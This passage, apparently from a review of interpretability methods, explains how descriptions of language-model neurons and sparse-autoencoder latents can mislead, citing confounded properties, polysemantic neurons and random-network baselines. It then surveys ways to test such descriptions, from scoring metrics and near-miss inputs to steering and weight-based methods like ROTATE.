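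In a second version, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different part of its activation range. If a latent simply detects one thing, weak and strong passages should look alike, and nobody should be able to find the odd one. When one passage was weak and the other four were among the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B found the weak one 51 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be simple detectors with a single meaning. When four passages were weak and one was strong, Llama was right only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The weak passages may have so little in common that one of them looks more out of place than the strong one does.

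### Properties that occur together

Corpus search can't separate two properties that always appear in the same passages. Cardoso and colleagues give the example of a concept that the corpus mentions in only one language. A latent's top passages would then look the same whether it responds to the concept or to the language.

Some published labels look like mistakes of this kind. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), one latent separates Italian subjects from others almost perfectly, but GPT-4o described it as responding to names of researchers and scientific authors. *SAEExplainer* discusses a latent that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Text written to fit that label didn't activate the latent, because it responds to the programming language Dart. In both cases the label may well describe the top-activating passages accurately but miss what activates the latent.

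Researchers often look for latents that represent reasoning by comparing text in which a model works through a problem with ordinary text, and selecting the latents whose activations differ most. But worked solutions also contain phrases such as "wait" and "let us consider", and the selected latents may be responding to those phrases rather than to reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents that best distinguished reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into ordinary web text. This produced a statistically significant increase in activation for 45 to 90 percent of the latents, although some of the increases were small.

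They also examined 248 of the latents that had not responded to the inserted tokens. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent detected, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should still activate the latent, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. None of the latents passed these tests. Many responded to ways of opening a solution, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this from sparse autoencoders. Suppose the activation vector for a piece of reasoning is

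$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread over many other directions. In an idealized autoencoder with one latent per direction, the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ shrinks every coordinate $h_i$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes those smaller than that:

$$z_i = \operatorname{sign}(h_i)\,\max\left(|h_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

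Suppose $a = b = 1$, there are 100 other directions, and $\lambda = 0.4$. The autoencoder shrinks the cue word's coordinate from 1 to 0.8. The rest of the vector, which carries the reasoning, is about as long as the cue's part, but it is spread over 100 coordinates that are typically around 0.1 each, and nearly all of those disappear. By the formula that Ma and colleagues prove, at most about 5 percent of the reasoning part's squared length survives on average.

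Real autoencoders learn their directions and are less tidy than this, and the paper presents the argument only as motivation. In the experiments, Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a latent with a real but imperfect connection to reasoning would probably fail too. Testing latents one at a time would also miss any reasoning that is spread over many of them. The result still shows that a large difference in a latent's activation between two sets of text is weak evidence about which of their many differences it responds to.

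### Several meanings in one neuron

Top passages can also hide that a neuron is polysemantic, if most of them share one meaning. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to count the meanings of neurons in three recent models. They collected passages from chat conversations and web pages that strongly activated each neuron, and had GPT-4o describe what activates it. GPT-4o then split its descriptions into single conditions, and a clustering program grouped the similar ones. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had 4.5 to 5.5 groups on average, depending on the layer. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, the averages were between 2.2 and 2.5.

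These numbers are rough. Liu and colleagues studied only the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often, which are probably more polysemantic than most. Some of the groups also overlap. An earlier method had described one Llama neuron as responding to certain American cities, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. *NeuronScope* gives it three meanings, which look more like one meaning at three levels of detail: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world.

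The method can also lose meanings. GPT-4o's first descriptions of another Llama neuron mentioned words such as "Calculate", the beginnings of comments in code, and faulty code. The final list has six entries, all about programming, and omits calculation. The method also misses meanings that appear only at lower activations, because it starts from the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. So the study is good evidence that one description is often not enough for a neuron, but its count of how many a neuron needs is not reliable.

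### Convincing explanations of random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features seem to make sense even in an untrained network, which has learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 latents from each autoencoder. They scored the descriptions by how well Llama could use them to tell whether highlighted tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the latent.

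For the largest model, the trained and random versions scored similarly. Scores fell to nearly the level of guessing only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so that even the same word looked different each time. In the smallest models, the trained version scored noticeably higher. This agrees with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

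The descriptions of latents from random networks can be true. A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so a latent can be active on the word "because" and nothing else. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the network had learned something about causes. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores didn't reflect. Latents from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those from trained networks responded to a wider variety in later layers. They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have succeeded on trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders fail on them.

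*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many such cases. Its title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. The paper reproduces the effect with 300 sentences from film reviews and a BERT whose weights are all random. Some components of the network's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations could partly predict whether it was.

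Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, as it did for the salmon. It would not remove effects like those in the Pythia experiment, which are far above chance but no larger than in a random network. To detect those, a researcher has to run the same analysis on a random network and compare the results.

Cardoso and colleagues mention explanations of random networks as a reason to construct inputs instead of searching a corpus, since a constructed input does cause the activation. Constructing inputs helps against coincidences in the corpus, but it probably doesn't prevent convincing explanations of random networks. If a latent in a random network responds to a single token, a token search could find that token, and the result would look just as convincing as one from a trained network.

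### From BERT neurons to SAE latents

SAE latents in current models are probably less prone to the original illusion than BERT's neurons were. A BERT neuron has some value for every sentence, so it has a top ten in any corpus, even one that contains nothing relevant to it. A latent is zero on most text, so if nothing in a corpus activates it, the search returns no passages and there is no false pattern to find. Latents are also active on particular tokens, which shows the reader where to look, while the BERT experiment used one vector for a whole sentence.

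Modern searches also use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that this helped in its study of neurons that promote a particular next token. Each neuron's top passages came from at least two parts of the Pile, so a consistent pattern was stronger evidence than one from a single source. The paper acknowledges that a neuron's top passages could still be misleading if only one kind of text activated it strongly. Paulo and Belrose's above-chance accuracy on weakly activating passages also suggests that a latent's top examples usually have some connection to the rest of its activation range.

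The failures involving reasoning came from SAE latents, in models as recent as Gemma 3. Sparse latents avoid the problem of irrelevant corpora, but their top-activating examples can still mislead when two properties occur together, and the sparsity penalty may even favor the more superficial property.

None of these studies repeated the four-corpus comparison on SAE latents, which would be the most direct test. The closest result comes from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, who found that descriptions of latents were about equally good whether or not the examples came from the autoencoder's own training data. That is reassuring, but different descriptions can get similar scores. For neuron 221, a description about songs could score well on Quora, and one about dated events could score well on Wikipedia.

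## Testing an explanation before relying on it

A description of a feature predicts how the feature will respond to text beyond the examples used to write it, so people can test it on new text. For neuron 221, the description "questions about the meaning of a song" would have failed as soon as someone tried it on Wikipedia. The checks below run roughly from least to most effort, and most of them require a way to score a description.

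### How a description gets a score

Simulation, OpenAI's scoring method for GPT-2 XL, correlates token-by-token predictions with the actual activations. In detection, a language model reads the description and judges which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the description. In generation, the model writes new texts from the description, and a program measures whether they activate the feature.

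Detection and fuzzing are popular because they are fast. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports times of about 4 seconds for these methods and 74 for simulation, with a correlation of 0.61 between the two kinds of score. Using both detection and fuzzing can show what is wrong with a description. Paulo and colleagues note that a description that names the right tokens but not their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. This would probably happen with the label "the word 'stop'" for the feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

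A high score doesn't prove that the scoring model used the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the fuzzing results that Neuronpedia stores for 500 latents of GPT-2 Small. The pipeline had trimmed most activating passages so that the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979 (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages). The language models that did the scoring got 0.838.

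Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. If the marks in the inactive passages fell at random positions, the rule scores only 0.880 and no longer reliably beats the models. But a second rule, which just counts the marks, scores 0.969 wherever they fell.

The language models probably didn't take the shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But the score alone can't rule it out, so Chen compares each score with that of the best rule that ignores the description, and with the score after shuffling the descriptions among the features. On ordinary text cut at random places, a commercial model called Jev reached an average simulation score of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and that gap is better evidence than the 0.331 alone.

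### Why a balanced test flatters a description

Most features are rarely active, but the usual tests contain about as many active passages as inactive ones. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1 percent of a million tokens. Its description picks out 90 percent of the active tokens and, by mistake, 1 percent of the inactive ones. The table compares the whole corpus with a balanced test of 2,000 tokens:

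| | Whole corpus | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Active tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inactive tokens | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Active tokens picked | 900 | 900 |
| Inactive tokens picked | 9,990 | 10 |
| Share of picked tokens that are active | 8.3% | 98.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |

The share in the fifth row is the description's precision. Precision is nearly perfect on the balanced test, but in real text, eleven out of twelve tokens picked using the description would be wrong. Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because it weights the two error rates equally however rare the feature is. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal it either. It is 99.0 percent on the whole corpus, but a description that never picked any token would score 99.9 percent.

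*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turns this problem into a test of the metrics. The test takes the correct labels for a feature and adds about as many wrong ones at random, to simulate a description that is too broad. A useful metric's score should drop by more than 0.001. Suppose 1,000 tokens in a million are active and the description is perfect. Adding 1,000 wrong tokens halves the precision but lowers balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, so balanced accuracy fails. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of active tokens picked), drops from 1 to 0.67. A second test removes half of the correct labels, to simulate a description that is too narrow.

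Five of the 18 metrics, including F1 and ordinary correlation, passed both tests. Correlation failed when half of the passages were among the most activating and half were random, which is how OpenAI chose passages for simulation. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the metrics on units whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. On a scale where 1 means that every correct description outscored every wrong one, ordinary correlation scored 0.88, and the version that mixes top-activating and random inputs scored 0.66.

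A balanced test can still expose a description that is simply wrong. To estimate how it would do on real text, one can measure the two rates separately and combine them with the feature's actual frequency $r$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r h}{r h + (1 - r) m}$$

where $h$ is the share of active tokens picked and $m$ the share of inactive tokens picked. In the example, precision reaches one half only if $m$ falls to about 0.09 percent. A test with 100 inactive tokens can't tell that apart from 1 percent, so it takes thousands of inactive tokens to measure $m$ at all well.

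### A second corpus

The easiest check is to score the same description on text from another source. This exposes patterns that come from the corpus, as the patterns for neuron 221 did. It misses anything that both corpora share, such as a concept that appears only in English.

Scores vary a lot for reasons other than the quality of the description, so a lower score on the second corpus doesn't prove that the description is bad. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports average simulation scores between 0.57 and 0.71 for latents of a small Pythia model on four corpora, but the scores of individual latents moved so much that the averages were misleading. The ten best-scoring latents on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than two random sets would. Both corpora are general text, so specialized latents can't explain the low overlap.

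Much of the variation was due to chance. For simulation on the Pythia model, the random choice of activating examples accounted for 59 percent of the variance. It therefore makes sense to score a description again on a fresh sample from the first corpus before attributing a change in score to the second corpus. Detection was the most stable of the four methods that van der Ben and colleagues compared, although it was far from reliable when the corpus or the sample changed. Fuzzing scores changed considerably even when a description was only reworded, and the researchers advise against relying on fuzzing alone.

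### The whole activation range

A description written from the passages that activate a latent most strongly may not fit the rest. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this by dividing documents into bins according to how strongly they activate the latent, with an extra bin for documents that don't activate it. A language model reads the description and guesses the bin for each of 50 documents, and the score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true bins. A description that fits only the top bin gives the model no basis for assigning documents to the others.

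*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) computes two scores, responsiveness and purity, from one set of passages that activate a feature strongly or weakly. A language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept. Responsiveness is high if passages with the concept tend to activate the feature more than passages without it. Purity is high if the strongest activations occur only on passages with the concept. A feature that responds to both magnets and films would have low purity with the description "magnets", even if every passage about magnets activated it.

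When Puri and colleagues scored published descriptions of Llama 3.1 neurons, many had high simulation scores but low purity. Keeping only the tenth with the highest simulation scores lowered purity. So a description can score well in simulation without revealing that the neuron is polysemantic, which is one of the main things a person would want to know about it. However, van der Ben and colleagues found that purity depends heavily on which passages happen to be in the sample.

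### Near misses

Random inactive passages are too easy a test because they rarely contain anything close to the concept, so they can't show where the concept ends. Suppose a latent's description is "prices in dollars" and the latent is active on "The ticket cost $40". Changing one property at a time gives "The ticket cost €40", "The ticket cost 40 dollars" and "The ticket had 40 pages". If the latent is still active on the price in euros, the description is too narrow. If it is inactive on "40 dollars", it may respond to the dollar sign itself, and a line of code containing one would be a good next test.

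A person can only test for confusions they think of. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds harder cases automatically. For each latent, its test includes up to 50 passages in which that latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. These passages are likely to be about a related topic, but the method can only find ones that are already in the corpus.

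Testing a description on near misses also requires people to decide what it means. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* points out that more than 30 percent of OpenAI's descriptions contain the words "related to". One covers pizza and related food items, which might mean Italian food, pizza toppings or both. Another mentions years, "mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which leaves it unclear whether 1995 would count against the description.

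### New texts written to order

A language model can write texts that cover cases the corpus lacks, and it does so without information about which texts activate the feature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* ran this test on descriptions that OpenAI had scored highly and found an average F1 of only 0.56. The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's scores. OpenAI's scores covered a narrow range, which tends to weaken a correlation, but within that range a higher score evidently didn't indicate a better description.

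Generated texts can also show that a description leaves out context. Puri and colleagues report a latent that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". The description scored high on responsiveness and purity in natural passages, but generated sentences about belts did not activate the latent strongly.

Tests on generated texts favor descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all cats but its description is "black cats", every generated text about black cats will activate it, and the test will never include a white cat. Checking whether the description also fits real passages that activate the feature corrects for this. The F1 scores above include this check.

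The texts that shouldn't activate the feature also need careful selection. A language model that has to avoid a concept may write unnaturally, so Puri and colleagues take these texts from a corpus. Many studies also use tests that are easy to pass. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) built features from groups of neurons that are active together in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. More than 75 percent of these features responded more to five sentences written to fit their description than to five neutral ones. That is a reasonable minimum, but a feature can pass with only a slight difference in response.

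### Searching for counterexamples

Every check so far uses text that someone wrote. A token search can look for strong activation in any sequence of tokens, and banning the words that the description covers turns the search into a test, much as Thompson and colleagues banned the output word they were studying. If a search without digits or currency symbols finds that "owes him a grand" strongly activates the latent described as responding to dollar prices, the description has to change.

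A search for high activation can show that a description is too narrow, but it can't find texts that fit the description and don't activate the feature. Finding no counterexample isn't strong evidence that the description is right, because runs of the same search can give very different results. An unreadable counterexample needs to be tested again in an ordinary sentence before it counts against the description.

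Even a crude search for activating inputs can show that a label is wrong. Neuronpedia listed some latents of Gemma 2 2B as dead, in effect claiming that nothing activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 150 generated sentences and 1,450 random combinations of promising tokens on each of 1,850 such latents. They activated 62 percent of those in the residual stream, but only 9 percent of those in the feed-forward layers. For 73 percent of the latents they activated, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Those one-token prompts show that the corpus search had missed inputs that activate the latents, but they are little evidence of what the latents do in normal text.

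### Changing the feature

The checks above test what activates a feature. Finding out whether the model uses the feature requires changing its activation and seeing whether the output changes. For example, GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* describes replacing a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, it should now answer 2001.

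On most tasks, neurons selected by their descriptions had about as much effect as random neurons. Neurons selected because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, which shows that the test could detect an effect. Even this required changing hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron was enough. A description can therefore be right about what activates a neuron even if changing that neuron alone has no effect.

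The usual alternative is steering, which means amplifying a feature while the model writes. Puri and colleagues count how many continuations express the described concept, with $R_0$ as the share when the feature is set to zero and $R_{\max}$ as the highest share at any strength:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 10 percent of continuations without the feature and in 55 percent at the best strength, the score is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5.

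A feature can pass the tests on inputs and still do poorly at steering. Shafran and colleagues built features from groups of neurons that were about as good as publicly available SAE latents at telling activating sentences from neutral ones, but better than those latents at steering. If a feature fails the steering test, that is a reason not to use its description for controlling the model, but the description may still be worth keeping as an account of what activates the feature.

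### Descriptions from the output side

A researcher who cares mainly about a feature's effect on the output can describe the feature from that effect, without searching for text that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this in two ways. VocabProj lists the words that the feature's direction promotes. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

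To test the descriptions, they steered the model with the feature and with two random ones, then had GPT-4o mini pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Descriptions from the output side generally did better on this test, while descriptions from activating passages did better at predicting which sentences activate the feature. The differences were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three sources usually gave the best results on both tests.

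The two kinds of description often disagree. In a sample of 100 latents, Gur-Arieh and colleagues judged 41 percent of the description pairs similar and 13 percent unrelated. In the rest, one description was more general than the other or covered a different aspect of the latent. All of these descriptions had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among latents in general.

These methods work only for features that words can express. They would return a meaningless list for a feature that tracks a token's position in the text. VocabProj also does worse in early layers, whose activations are further from the model's output. The steering test is also noisy.

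### Reading a neuron's weights with ROTATE

A list of promoted words is hard to interpret when a neuron is polysemantic, because the words for its different meanings are mixed together. ROTATE, the method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tries to separate them first. It starts from a neuron's weight vector $w$ and looks for a nearby vector $v$ that gives high scores to only a few tokens. If $z$ is the list of token scores for $v$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its kurtosis measures how far a few scores stand out:

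$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 0. If one token in 100 has a high score and the other 99 share a low one, the kurtosis is about 95. ROTATE minimizes

$$L = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

where the last two terms keep $v$ close to the neuron's own weights. It then hides the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, 50 times for each weight vector. The resulting vectors are the neuron's parts.

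The paper's faithfulness score is the share of parts whose generated texts activate the neuron significantly more than neutral texts do. For comparison, the researchers described each neuron with the SAE latents whose directions best matched its weights. Depending on how they described the latents, these scored between 0.33 and 0.49. The table shows the better SAE score for each layer:

| Model and layer | ROTATE | SAE latents | Random |
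|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

ROTATE is clearly ahead, but more than half of its parts in Gemma fail a test that only requires more activation than neutral text produces.

The researchers also removed one part at a time from a neuron's weights. The neuron's activation fell almost to zero on passages they had matched to that part and hardly changed on others. This result follows partly from the matching method, because they paired each passage with the part most aligned with the model's activations on that passage.

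Merging the parts' descriptions into a description of the whole neuron gave more independent evidence. On passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a language model preferred ROTATE's descriptions to those from a strong method that starts from activating passages 63 to 69 percent of the time. ROTATE's advantage over a simpler method, which combines the top passages with the words the neuron promotes, nearly disappeared on the passages that activated the neuron most strongly. Reading the weights therefore seems most useful for the part of the activation range that top examples leave out.

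Like the methods of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, ROTATE finds only meanings that align with the vocabulary, and the researchers chose the layers for the main experiments because those layers align well with it. Splitting the neurons requires no text and takes about four hours on one GPU for a layer of Gemma 2 2B. But the language model that described each part also received the passages that most activated that part in a sample of 2 million tokens, so the scores in the table still depend partly on a corpus search.
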